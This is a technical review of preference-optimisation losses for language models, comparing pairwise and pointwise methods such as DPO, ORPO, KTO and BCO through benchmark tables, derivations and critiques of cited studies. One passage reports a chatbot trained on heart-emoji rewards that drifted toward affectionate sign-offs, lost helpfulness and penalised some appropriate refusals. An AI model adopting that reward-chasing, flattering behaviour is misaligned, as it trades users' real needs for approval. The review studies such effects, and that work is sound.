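Each run started with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training. In the main chat experiments, the first stage used 207,865 UltraChat conversations and the second used 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs. Six of the eight losses already used two stages, but ORPO and ASFT normally combine them, so the researchers first checked that separating the stages didn't hurt performance. With Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO scored 24.1 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 with separate stages and 14.8 in its original form. ASFT scored 16.4 and 14.5, respectively.

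ORPO and ASFT also lack a β. The researchers added one by multiplying the log-odds, so ASFT's alignment term became

−log σ(βo_w) − log σ(−βo_l)

Tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.46 points with ORPO and 8.27 points with ASFT. On a summarisation task, it raised ASFT's score by 43.4 points. A comparison with β left at 1 would have made ASFT, a pointwise loss, look far weaker than it is.

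For each loss, the researchers tried at least six values of β, in most cases with four learning rates, and reported the best score. However, they tried only one learning rate for SimPO at 8B, and skipped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO on the Llama models. More importantly, the best 8B learning rate for DPO and IPO was the highest tried, while the best for APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO was the lowest, so a wider search might have improved either group.

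Reporting the best of about two dozen runs also favours lucky ones, so the researchers also averaged each loss's top three configurations. At 8B, the lowest pairwise average (25.7) was higher than the highest pointwise average (22.8), so a single lucky run can't explain the gap.

### Where the groups separate

The table gives each loss's best score. For summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), the score is the percentage of 500 cases in which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to the reference summary. For chat, it is the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2. For maths, it is the average percentage of correct answers on six sets of problems. The last column is the pairwise group's average minus the pointwise group's.

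| Model and task | DPO | IPO | SimPO | ORPO | APO-Zero | NCA | Cal-DPO | ASFT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 91.2 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 87.2 | +0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 11.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 10.6 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 20.8 | +5.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | 30.2 | 30.0 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 29.0 | +0.84 |
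| Qwen 2.5 14B, maths | 32.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 30.8 | +1.49 |

The result is clearest for Llama 3.1 8B, where even the worst pairwise loss beat the best pointwise one by 3.6 points. The pairwise group also led by 4.85 points on ArenaHard, another chat benchmark judged by a language model, and by 0.25 points out of 10 on MT-Bench, which a different model, Kimi K2.5, scored. Without the length correction, the lead on AlpacaEval 2 grows to 7.36 points. The pairwise models therefore probably wrote somewhat longer answers and scored higher because of it, but most of their lead remains after the correction.

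With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise loss on both AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, though sometimes narrowly. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO, a pairwise loss, scored 23.1 and Cal-DPO, a pointwise loss, scored 22.5. The gap between them was wider on ArenaHard, where they scored 22.3 and 12.7.

The maths results matter because a program can check the answers, so they don't depend on a judge's taste. At 14B, the scores of the pairwise and pointwise losses don't overlap. At 7B they do, with two pointwise losses, Cal-DPO and ASFT, scoring higher than SimPO, which is pairwise.

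Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the pairwise and pointwise losses as statistically similar at 3B. This is true of the length-corrected scores and MT-Bench, but on ArenaHard all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones at 3B too. The lead was only 1.40 points, but all the scores were low. IPO and SimPO scored 6.8 and 6.4, against 5.1 for NCA and 4.8 for Cal-DPO, so the first two were about a third higher on average. The ratio for these four losses is almost the same at 8B. Whether the gap appears only in the larger model therefore depends on the benchmark.

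The usual ranking of losses also may not hold when there is very little supervised fine-tuning data. With only 3% of UltraChat, or about 6,200 conversations, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO at 8B. Pairwise losses were generally ahead once the share exceeded 5%, and all eight losses reached at least 95% of their full-data score at around 10%.

The researchers tested the difference between the groups with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. On all four chat metrics at 8B, the pairwise-pointwise split gave the largest gap of the 70, so p = 1/70, or 0.014. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with two groups of four.

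The test also assumes that the eight methods would be interchangeable if the grouping didn't matter, but some of them are closely related. DPO, SimPO and ORPO apply the same function to different scores, and all eight models of a given size start from the same fine-tuned model. The four metrics are measured on the same eight trained models, so four p-values of 0.014 are not four separate confirmations. The test also can't show what would happen with another preference dataset. The agreement between Llama, Mistral and Qwen is better evidence than the p-values.

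### Keeping the score and changing the form

The eight losses differ in more than whether they are pairwise, so a cleaner test keeps the score fixed and changes only how it enters the loss. ORPO and ASFT allow this comparison because both use log-odds. At 8B parameters, ORPO scored 7.4 points higher than ASFT on AlpacaEval 2, while at 3B the two were level.

Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more pairs for the Qwen models. One uses the score from AlphaPO, a variant of SimPO:

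r = (β/α) · (1 − π(y | x)^(−α/|y|))

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response and α controls the shape of the curve. The other score, called forward KL, comes from a generalisation of DPO and is −β · π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x). The researchers put each score into the DPO loss and into the plain pointwise loss, and tuned the two forms separately. The table gives the average maths scores.

| Score | 7B pairwise | 7B pointwise | 14B pairwise | 14B pointwise |
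|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO, ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise form of the loss did better than the pointwise form in all six comparisons, and the gap was larger at 14B each time. This is the best evidence that the form of the loss matters in itself. The score mattered too, since forward KL did worse than the other scores in either form.

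Unlike the pairwise form, the pointwise form has a fixed zero that separates good scores from bad ones. This zero is a poor fit for scores that are always negative, such as the forward KL score and AlphaPO's score when α is positive, as it was in all the best runs. With these scores, both σ(r_w) and σ(r_l) stay below one half, so the total score gradient is always negative and the loss pushes every prompt's offset up no matter how good its responses are. A pointwise loss with a movable zero might have done better, so the results for these two scores reflect the harm from this particular zero as well as from having a zero at all.

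### The capacity explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by what each loss rewards once a model ranks some of the pairs correctly. Further training can then correct pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, or shift all the scores for a prompt up or down together. A pairwise loss rewards only the corrections, while a pointwise loss also rewards the shifts because its total score gradient is usually not zero. If the model can represent only a limited number of patterns, learning to remove each prompt's offset leaves less room for ranking difficult pairs.

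The choice between pairwise and pointwise losses should matter only when the task is moderately difficult for the model. On a very hard task, the model lacks the capacity to remove the prompt-specific offsets, so both losses do about equally well. On an easy task, it has enough capacity to both remove the offsets and rank pairs. In between, it can remove the offsets only by ranking pairs less well. The researchers place chat training at 3B in the hard range, summaries at 3B in the easy range, and chat training at 7B and 8B in the middle.

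Gorbatovski and colleagues appear to have found the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses before they had an explanation for it. The abstract of their ICLR 2025 workshop version reports that the form of the loss is the key factor but doesn't mention prompt-specific bias, which the abstract of the May 2025 revision does mention. Working in that order is fine, but a pattern gives little support to an explanation built to fit it.

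The ranges are also hard to test because nobody measured difficulty separately from the results. Summaries and chat differ in length, subject and source of labels as well as in difficulty. The 3B and 8B Llama models come from different releases, so they differ in more than capacity. Varying capacity and difficulty independently would require training several sizes of one model on the same pairs, and training one size on pairs of graded difficulty.

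A simpler explanation of the pattern is that models can't differ much on a benchmark when their scores are near the top or bottom of its range. Among the 14B maths models, the pairwise group leads by 0.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems on which most of them score about 87%. It leads by 3.8 points on the harder MATH500, where scores are between 50% and 55%, and by 0.1 points on the 2024 problems of AIME, a difficult competition, where all the models score about 2%. The same trained models are used in all three tests, so their capacity and training are constant.

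On summarization, seven of the eight losses win more than 90% of the time, which leaves little room for a gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. The low chat scores at 3B may also narrow the gap, but they can't fully explain why it is small, because the pairwise lead at 3B on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 is small even as a proportion of the scores.

### A network with one to eight hidden units

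Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the explanation under controlled conditions on the artificial data described earlier, in which each prompt is a random number and each response has a quality.

1. They generated 2,000 pairs, in one condition with the offset of 0.9 on about half the prompts and in the other without it.
2. They labelled the response with the higher quality as chosen, with almost no noise.
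3. They trained a small neural network with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 8 hidden units on 80% of the pairs. It receives the prompt's number and one response's quality, and outputs a score.
4. On the other 20%, they measured how often the chosen response got the higher score. They also calculated the ICC of the scores.

The researchers repeated this with 1,000 random seeds for each loss, tuning the learning rate and keeping β at 1. DPO, SimPO and ORPO are identical here because the network outputs a score rather than a probability.

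Without an added offset, all the losses were equally accurate, and the ICC approached −1 as the networks grew. With the offset, the pointwise losses lowered the ICC more than the pairwise losses did, and they lowered it more with three hidden units than with one. Accuracy roughly followed the predicted pattern. The accuracies overlapped with one hidden unit, the pairwise losses were clearly more accurate with three, and the difference disappeared above four.

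So a pointwise loss can reduce ranking accuracy in order to remove offsets, at least in a very small network. But unlike in language model training, the network in this toy task receives the quality of the response, which decides the label. It can rank every pair correctly with any score that rises with quality, and a single hidden unit can compute one, such as max(0, quality + 1). If a network trained with a pairwise loss misranks pairs here, the training procedure has failed to find an easy solution, since even the smallest network has enough capacity.

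Removing the offset is harder. The network has to subtract 0.9 for half the prompts and nothing for the rest, which takes roughly two more units. The experiment thus compares an easy ranking task with a harder task that only the pointwise losses require. The explanation depends mainly on offsets and difficult pairs competing for capacity, but the experiment has no difficult pairs that could use the spare capacity. A fairer version would give the network a description of each response and require it to infer the quality.

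Offsets also don't affect the accuracy measure, so removing them could not have improved a network's result. The experiment therefore can't show whether removing them is desirable.

### Offsets in the trained language models

Gorbatovski and colleagues also calculated the ICC of the scores that their best language models gave to the training and validation pairs. At 8B, models trained with pairwise losses had higher ICCs than those trained with pointwise losses, as the explanation predicts. At 3B, the results were mixed for both chat and summaries, and the small UltraFeedback validation set gave wide confidence intervals.

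The mixed result for chat at 3B is not a serious problem, because a model without spare capacity shouldn't be able to remove offsets. The result for summaries is harder to explain, because they are supposed to be the easy case, in which a model trained with a pointwise loss has enough capacity to remove the offsets and also rank the pairs. Its ICC should then be clearly lower than that of a model trained with a pairwise loss, and its benchmark score should be just as good.

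A lower ICC doesn't necessarily mean smaller offsets. If the offsets have a variance of 1 and the two scores in each pair are 2 apart, the variance within pairs is also 1 and the ICC is 0. If training widens every gap to 4 and leaves the offsets alone, the variance within pairs rises to 4 and the ICC falls to −0.6. The lower ICCs of the pointwise losses at 8B could therefore come from wider gaps rather than smaller offsets. Reporting the variance of the offsets separately would show whether the offsets are smaller. Even then, the evidence would be a correlation between offsets and benchmark scores across eight losses that differ in other ways.

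### Another possible reason for the gap

The tuned values of β suggest a different explanation. A pairwise loss can stop training on pairs the model already ranks well, but the pointwise losses in these runs mostly could not, because their best values of β were so small that the loss was nearly linear.

If an 8B model's log-probability for the chosen response has fallen by 100 since the start of training and its log-probability for the rejected response by 600, the model has a gap of 500 in the right direction. With its best β of 0.001, IPO has reached its target and stops pushing. DPO, with β at 0.003, pushes the two responses apart with 36% of its original strength. NCA, with β at 0.0003, still does so with 98% of its original strength, and its push on both scores in the same direction is only about 7% as large as its push to separate them.

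In this example, NCA's extra training almost entirely widens a gap that is already wide and hardly changes the offset. Gorbatovski and colleagues mention that pointwise losses keep pushing on easy pairs, but they treat this as part of removing offsets. The two effects are separable, since a linear loss keeps widening gaps without changing the offsets.

But the two explanations may be connected. A larger β would make NCA's updates on easy pairs shrink sooner, but it would also strengthen the pull on offsets. The researchers tried values up to 0.05 and got their best result near the bottom of the range. Perhaps the harm from the stronger pull outweighed the benefit of the smaller updates, in which case the original explanation is partly right.

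Limited evidence suggests that concentrating on difficult pairs helps a pointwise loss. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) adds a hinge to APO-Zero to direct training towards hard examples. The method's developers report a modest gain of 1.4 points in the length-corrected AlpacaEval score.

A more direct test of the capacity explanation would be to add a penalty λb² to the DPO loss, where b is the pair's offset, and increase λ from zero. The part of the loss that separates the responses would stay the same, so any fall in ranking accuracy would come from the penalty. Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether the fall is largest for mid-sized models.

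### Comparisons with smaller or opposite differences

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found much smaller differences between losses. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, on maths pairs generated by the model itself. The alternatives included IPO, ORPO, Cal-DPO, KTO and a version of APO. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. No alternative was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple tests, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

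This contradicts Gorbatovski and colleagues less than it seems to. ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not statistically significant in Li's study, so the study could easily have missed gaps as small as the 0.8 and 1.5 points in the Qwen experiments above. Li's model is also small, and the capacity explanation might predict little difference between losses in a small model.

Li used the same settings throughout, with β at 0.1. This is a fair test of swapping one loss for another without tuning, but it can't show which loss is best. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' search with Qwen 2.5 7B, the best β was 0.1 for DPO, 0.0003 for Cal-DPO and 20 for SimPO. The poor SimPO result at 1.5B may therefore be due to a lack of tuning.

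Li also compared four of these losses at different model sizes. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. KTO is the only pointwise loss in it.

| Model size | DPO | IPO | SimPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 34.0 | 34.5 | 26.1 | 33.8 |
| 1.5B | 49.1 | 52.2 | 38.7 | 51.2 |
| 7B | 83.9 | 81.4 | 85.8 | 80.2 |

KTO is about level with DPO at 0.5B, ahead at 1.5B and behind all three pairwise losses at 7B. This is consistent with pairwise losses gaining an advantage as models get larger. But the three pairwise losses differ by up to 4.4 points at 7B, while KTO trails IPO by only about one point. The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and a software fault made repeated runs identical, so there is no estimate of the noise. One pointwise loss is also not enough to represent pointwise losses in general.

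The developers of SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, chose APO-Zero, a pointwise loss. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a reader's summary of their account, APO-Zero improved results on tasks like IFEval by 15 to 20 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning. This shows that a pointwise loss can work well, but not that DPO would have done worse.

The strongest case for a pointwise loss comes from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Besides DPO and APO-Zero, they tested APO-Down, with the loss σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l). Its total score gradient is σ(r_w)σ(−r_w), which is always positive, so the loss pushes the offset down. The table shows the largest improvement during training on two versions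 of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | DPO | APO-Zero | APO-Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two from other models | Worse of the two | +1.1, +4.3 | +0.8, +4.7 | +2.7, +4.8 |
| Better of two from the trained model | Worse of the two | +4.0, +5.2 | +4.7, +5.4 | +3.7, +4.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of the trained model's response | The original response | +0.6, +5.1 | +7.7, +6.0 | −1.1, −1.2 |
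| GPT-4 Turbo's own response | The trained model's response | −5.0, −3.1 | −1.7, −4.9 | −6.5, +1.7 |

On the revised responses, APO-Zero beat DPO by 7.1 points on the first version of the test and by 0.9 on the second. Averaged over all 18 checkpoints, its lead was 4.6 points on the first version and 1.6 on the second, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The first row is the closest to Gorbatovski and colleagues' data. In that row, APO-Zero had no consistent advantage over DPO, and its average over the checkpoints was lower than DPO's on both versions.

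Tuning could explain some of the difference between the two studies. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for every loss and trained for 18 epochs, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues' best DPO model at 8B used a β of 0.003 and a single epoch. Long training also gives DPO more time to lower the probability of chosen responses, especially when the chosen and rejected responses share most of their text, as a response and its light revision do. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also developed APO.

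Their results nevertheless bear on whether a loss should change the offset at all, a question Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open. APO-Down did best in the first row, where models weaker than the one in training wrote about 80% of the chosen responses. Making those responses more probable could make the model worse, even though they are better than the rejected ones. APO-Zero did best where GPT-4 Turbo had improved the model's own response, so raising the probability of the chosen text was clearly desirable. A developer should therefore compare a sample of the chosen responses with the model's own responses before choosing a loss that changes offsets.

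## Training on single rated responses

Those comparisons used paired data even for the pointwise losses, so every prompt had one response labeled good and one labeled bad. Feedback from a chat product isn't balanced this way, so the prompt alone may predict much of the label. A loss that scores each response separately will then train the model to reproduce this link between prompt and label.

### What cross-entropy learns from the prompt

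Suppose users mark 500 responses to writing prompts and 500 responses to coding prompts. They like 80% of the writing and 20% of the code. Give every response to one type of prompt the same score b, and let p be that type's share of good marks. The average binary cross-entropy is

−p log σ(b) − (1 − p) log σ(−b)

Its slope is σ(b) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(b) = p, which means

b = log[p/(1 − p)]

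The best score is +1.39 for writing and −1.39 for coding. These two scores reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.50 without any information about the responses, but the 2.77 gap between them does not help to choose between two answers to the same prompt. If each prompt has one good and one bad response, p is one half and b is zero.

An implicit reward can't reach both targets. Averaged over responses from the reference model, log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. If the rated responses came from the reference model, training can't raise the average implicit reward on writing prompts to 1.39, but it can lower the average on coding prompts to −1.39. With β at 0.1, reaching −1.39 would make typical coding responses about a million times less probable, including ones that users liked. In practice, training stops long before that, and the model also learns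 something about good code. But at the start, training pushes down four coding responses for every one it pushes up, and a bad rating doesn't show what the model should have written instead.

### KTO and its reference point

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for single marks. They drew on prospect theory, in which Kahneman and Tversky describe how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With s as the log-probability ratio between the trained model and the reference model, the loss for one response is

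good: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(s − z₀))]

bad: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − s))]

The λs are weights, and z₀ is the reference point, which in theory is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model on that prompt. If training raises a good response's score indiscriminately, the divergence also rises and the loss barely improves, so the model has to learn what made the response good.

Calculating the divergence would require sampling from the model, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, average the log-probability ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. All the examples in the batch share this value, so it can't correct for different offsets between writing and coding prompts.

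KTO also has no natural stopping point like 1.39. If every response to a type of prompt has the same value of u = β(s − z₀) and both weights are 1, the average loss is

p + (1 − 2p) · σ(u)

This loss always falls as u rises if p is above one half, and as u drops if p is below it. But the gradient shrinks as u moves away from zero, because it is proportional to σ(u)σ(−u), which is 0.25 at u = 0 and 0.007 at u = ±5.

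The weights correct for an overall imbalance between good and bad examples, not for differences between types of prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good examples 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, λ_D, the weight on each good example, would be 10 to 15 times the weight on each bad one. In the writing and coding example, half of all marks are good, so the rule allows equal weights, and the gap between the two types remains.

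KTO works without paired responses, at least on data adapted from preference pairs. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per UltraFeedback prompt, KTO scored 50.0 on GSM8K. It scored 53.5 with both responses, and DPO scored 40.0. On the OpenAssistant preference dataset, Mistral 7B trained with KTO on one response per prompt beat the dataset's own responses 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO, though the 90% intervals of about 3.6 points overlap. KTO also outperformed DPO on Llama-7B after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

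However, they discarded those examples at random, which leaves about the same share of good marks on every type of prompt. Keeping one response per prompt has the same effect if the choice is random. These experiments therefore test the effects of unpaired responses and overall imbalance, but not of prompts that predict whether a response is marked good.

Wang, Li and Liu (2025) show in *PIPA* that KTO implicitly assumes at least half the responses to every prompt are bad. In their derivation, z₀ equals the log-odds that a response to the prompt is bad, and z₀ is never negative. This assumption is wrong for the writing prompts above. One version of their method, PIPA-N, learns the log-odds instead. The learned term can absorb the +1.39 and −1.39, so the language model's score only has to capture differences between responses.

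PIPA-N beat KTO by 4.9 to 9.8 points on unpaired maths data, across two models and two benchmarks. It also won by 0.7 to 8.4 points on a paired version, where each problem had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. In three of the four comparisons, the two leads differed by less than 1.5 points, so most of the benefit probably came from something other than prompt imbalance. One possible reason is that PIPA-N estimates the log-odds anew at each token, which may also help it locate errors within a solution.

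### BCO's bound and reward shift

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use cross-entropy directly. BCO treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones. They justify this by proving that cross-entropy on a pair is always higher than the DPO loss, so lowering the first puts a lower ceiling on the second. The proof compares

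DPO loss = log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w))

cross-entropy = log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w) + e^(−r_w) + e^(r_l))

The bound is loose when the extra terms, e^(−r_w) + e^(r_l), are large. Subtracting a constant δ from both scores doesn't change the DPO loss but turns the extra terms into e^(−(r_w − δ)) + e^(r_l − δ). The product of these two terms doesn't depend on δ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when δ is the midpoint of the two scores, (r_w + r_l)/2.

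If every pair had its own δ, both shifted scores would lie half the gap from zero, and the cross-entropy would become

−2 log σ((r_w − r_l)/2)

This loss is pairwise, so the shift that makes the bound tightest also removes all sensitivity to the offset. For scores of 2 and 1, that shift lowers the cross-entropy from 1.44 to 0.95.

A single response has no midpoint between a good and a bad score, so BCO uses one δ for the whole dataset. This δ is halfway between the average scores of the good and bad responses, and BCO updates it as a moving average. Suppose one pair has scores of 2 and 1 and another has −1 and −2. The global δ is zero, so BCO still pushes the first pair's offset down and the second pair's offset up. For the writing and coding prompts, the best prompt-only scores become δ + 1.39 and δ − 1.39, which are as far apart as before.

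### Weighting the bad examples

The bound compares good and bad responses to the same prompts. To approximate this with unpaired data, the 2024 version of BCO multiplies the loss of each bad example by a density ratio,

w(x) = p₊(x)/p₋(x)

where p₊(x) is the frequency of prompt x among the good examples and p₋(x) is its frequency among the bad ones. Writing makes up 80% of the good examples and 20% of the bad ones, so its weight is 4. The weight for coding is ¼. The 100 bad writing examples then count as 400, matching the 400 good ones, and the 400 bad coding examples count as 100, matching the 100 good ones. The best prompt-only score is now zero for both types.

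Most prompts occur only once, so developers have to estimate the ratio. Jung and colleagues train a classifier to predict the mark from an embedding of the prompt, then use its odds, P(good | x)/P(bad | x), as the weight. These odds equal the density ratio only if the dataset has as many good examples as bad ones, which Jung and colleagues assume. In general, if q is the overall share of good examples, the odds are q/(1 − q) times the density ratio. The best prompt-only score then depends on how the code averages the loss:

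| Weight on bad examples | One average over all examples | Separate averages for good and bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| True density ratio | log[q/(1 − q)] | 0 |
| Classifier's odds | 0 | −log[q/(1 − q)] |

In each of the four cases, the score is the same for every type of prompt, so the gap between writing and coding disappears even when the sets differ in size. But if 90% of the marks are good, the two nonzero entries are +2.20 and −2.20. A moving δ can't cancel this offset, because δ follows the scores and the best score stays 2.20 away from it. Jung and colleagues write the loss with separate averages, so a developer using their formula should multiply the classifier's odds by (1 − q)/q.

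Weighting also reduces the effective number of examples, which is commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw². For the 500 bad examples above, the estimate is about 154. If users liked none of the coding responses, the bad marks on code would get zero weight.

The weighted dataset also has four times as much writing as coding, because the weights make the mix of prompts in the bad examples resemble the mix in the good ones. Training therefore concentrates on the prompts where the model already did well. Putting the inverse weights on the good examples would also balance the labels, but would favour coding instead.

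### The 2024 experiments and a later revision

The most relevant experiment by Jung and colleagues varied the identical prompt ratio, the share of prompts with both a chosen and a rejected response. Some tasks supplied mostly rejected responses. Jung and colleagues tested KTO, weighted BCO and unweighted BCO on 300 UltraFeedback prompts per task, comparing their responses with those of Llama-2-7b-chat. At a ratio of 0.25, KTO and unweighted BCO did worse than the supervised fine-tuned model on FLAN prompts. Weighted BCO did better than that model at every ratio tested.

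One would expect this if lopsided prompts do harm and weighting repairs it. The ShareGPT results fit less well. Weighting helped most noticeably at high ratios there, but it should change nothing when every prompt has both kinds of response, because the density ratio is then 1 everywhere. Noise is one possible reason for the mismatch, since a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points with 300 prompts.

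A second experiment came closer to a feedback log. Jung and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo's UltraFeedback responses and marked those with the top helpfulness rating as good and all others as bad. Chat prompts had a fairly even mix of marks, but FLAN and question-answering prompts had far fewer good ones. They then trained StableLM 2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and measured how often it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo:

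| Training loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.18% |
| With reward shift | 13.75% |
| With density-ratio weights | 14.84% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16% |

The last result used an average of eight classifiers to estimate the ratio. With one classifier the win rate was 14.60%, so more than half of the benefit of adding weights to the shift depended on a good estimate. (The paper's text gives different figures for this comparison, 21.59% and 25.09%.)

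Weighting examples by the classifier's uncertainty about the mark also beat KTO and unweighted BCO. This uncertainty is the same whether the classifier predicts an 80% or a 20% chance of a good mark, so these weights would not change the gap of 2.77 between writing and coding. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training less on prompts whose responses get mostly good or mostly bad marks, whether or not the weights remove those prompts' offsets.

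A 2025 revision of the paper defines BCO as cross-entropy plus the reward shift, without the weights, so a claim about "BCO" may refer to either version. In the revision, Jung and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models on HelpSteer2, counting a helpfulness rating of 4 as good and anything lower as bad. BCO beat DPO on all four, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller models. This is good evidence for using absolute ratings, but it hardly tests prompt imbalance, because HelpSteer2's human ratings have an ICC of about zero and its prompts therefore probably predict the good and bad labels poorly.

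The two groups also disagree about the shape of the loss. For a good response with a score of −5, BCO's gradient is at 99% of its maximum and KTO's is below 3%, assuming that both reference points are zero. Jung and colleagues consider this a weakness of KTO, because the examples that the model gets most wrong have little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider it protection against mislabelled examples, and report that replacing KTO's curve with log σ, which BCO uses, lowered the GSM8K score by 11.0 points. User clicks are noisy, which favours KTO's shape, but neither group tested the two shapes on real clicks.

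### Feedback from real users

Later tests of KTO have often still used single ratings made by splitting preference pairs. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) splits 61,100 UltraFeedback pairs this way, and *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) does the same with its own pairs. Every prompt then has one good and one bad rating, so neither paper can show how KTO handles logged feedback with unequal numbers of each.

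Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used production data from Meta's AI chatbot. Users can give a response a heart emoji, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. The hearts clustered in areas including personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bonded with the AI. The researchers trained a reward model with cross-entropy to predict whether a response would get a heart, then used it in reinforcement learning alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

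They raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%. This adds about 4.7 to the log-odds for every type of prompt, so it doesn't remove the differences between types. But they used the reward model to make comparisons on the same prompts, which cancels those differences. To compare ten versions of the chatbot, they scored each on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts. During training, they selected among four responses to the same prompt.

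In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the model with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more. The reward for helpfulness fell as the weight rose, and the model sometimes ended its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also penalised some appropriate refusals. Removing the prompt offset wouldn't fix these problems, because they concern which response to a prompt scores higher.

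Treating every response without a heart as bad is also doubtful when 99.9% of messages have none. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) addresses a related problem in personalisation by subtracting an estimated "positive bias" from the negative examples, and reports better results than its baselines.

Guo and colleagues report that their method, which subtracts the average mark from each mark before training, did about as well with one good mark per hundred bad ones as with balanced marks. Their theory considers one prompt at a time, but if a prompt has only one response, subtracting its own average leaves zero. A developer could instead subtract the average for similar prompts. Suppose a good mark is 1, a bad mark is 0, and the average is 0.8 for writing and 0.2 for coding. A good mark would then count as +0.2 on writing and +0.8 on coding, and a bad one as −0.8 and −0.2, so the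 marks for each type of prompt would add up to zero.

### When to collect a second response

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for binary feedback, but a developer who can still collect data could also get a second response to some of the same prompts. This is most useful when a prompt-only classifier predicts the marks well and some types of prompt have very few marks of one kind. Weighting works poorly for those types because it relies heavily on a few examples. In the example above, the developer would start with the coding prompts that have disliked responses, since the log contains few examples of code that users liked.

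Ideally, both responses should come from the same model. If the disliked responses come from an old log and the new ones from a stronger model, the source will predict the label, which caused problems in the experiments by He and colleagues. Raters should also mark each response as good or bad, because choosing between the two gives no information about the offset.

If every type of prompt already has plenty of positive and negative ratings, collecting a second response to each prompt adds less. Weighting or centring the existing ratings is then cheaper, and the rater budget may be better spent on checking whether users' clicks reflect the quality of the answers.

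## Cues that separate chosen from rejected on some prompts

Weighting, centring and second responses deal with differences between prompts, so they don't remove a cue that separates the chosen response from the rejected one on the same prompt. A pairwise loss learns the cue because subtracting one score from the other doesn't cancel the advantage it gives a response. A pointwise loss learns it by raising the score of the response with the cue and lowering the score of the other. The size of the advantage depends on the loss.

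### The lead that each loss gives to a cue

Suppose that in every pair for one type of prompt, exactly one response has the cue, and that raters chose it in a share q of the pairs. Suppose also that nothing else about the responses predicts the choice. Let d be the cue's lead, meaning the score of the response with the cue minus the score of the other. The average DPO loss is then

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

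This has the same form as the cross-entropy for the writing and coding prompts, with q in place of p, so it is lowest at

d = log[q/(1 − q)]

The implicit reward gap that minimizes DPO's loss is 2.20 when the response with the cue wins 90% of the time and 4.60 when it wins 99%. If that response always wins, no finite gap minimizes the loss, and DPO can keep lowering it by widening the gap.

IPO sets a limit, because it pulls the gap towards a fixed target. Let h be the cue's lead in log-ratios, before multiplying by β. The average loss is then

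q(h − 1/(2β))² + (1 − q)(h + 1/(2β))²

which is lowest at h = (2q − 1)/(2β). With β at 0.1 and q at 0.9, the best lead is 4, and it would be only 5 if the cue always won. DPO's best lead in the same units is 22.

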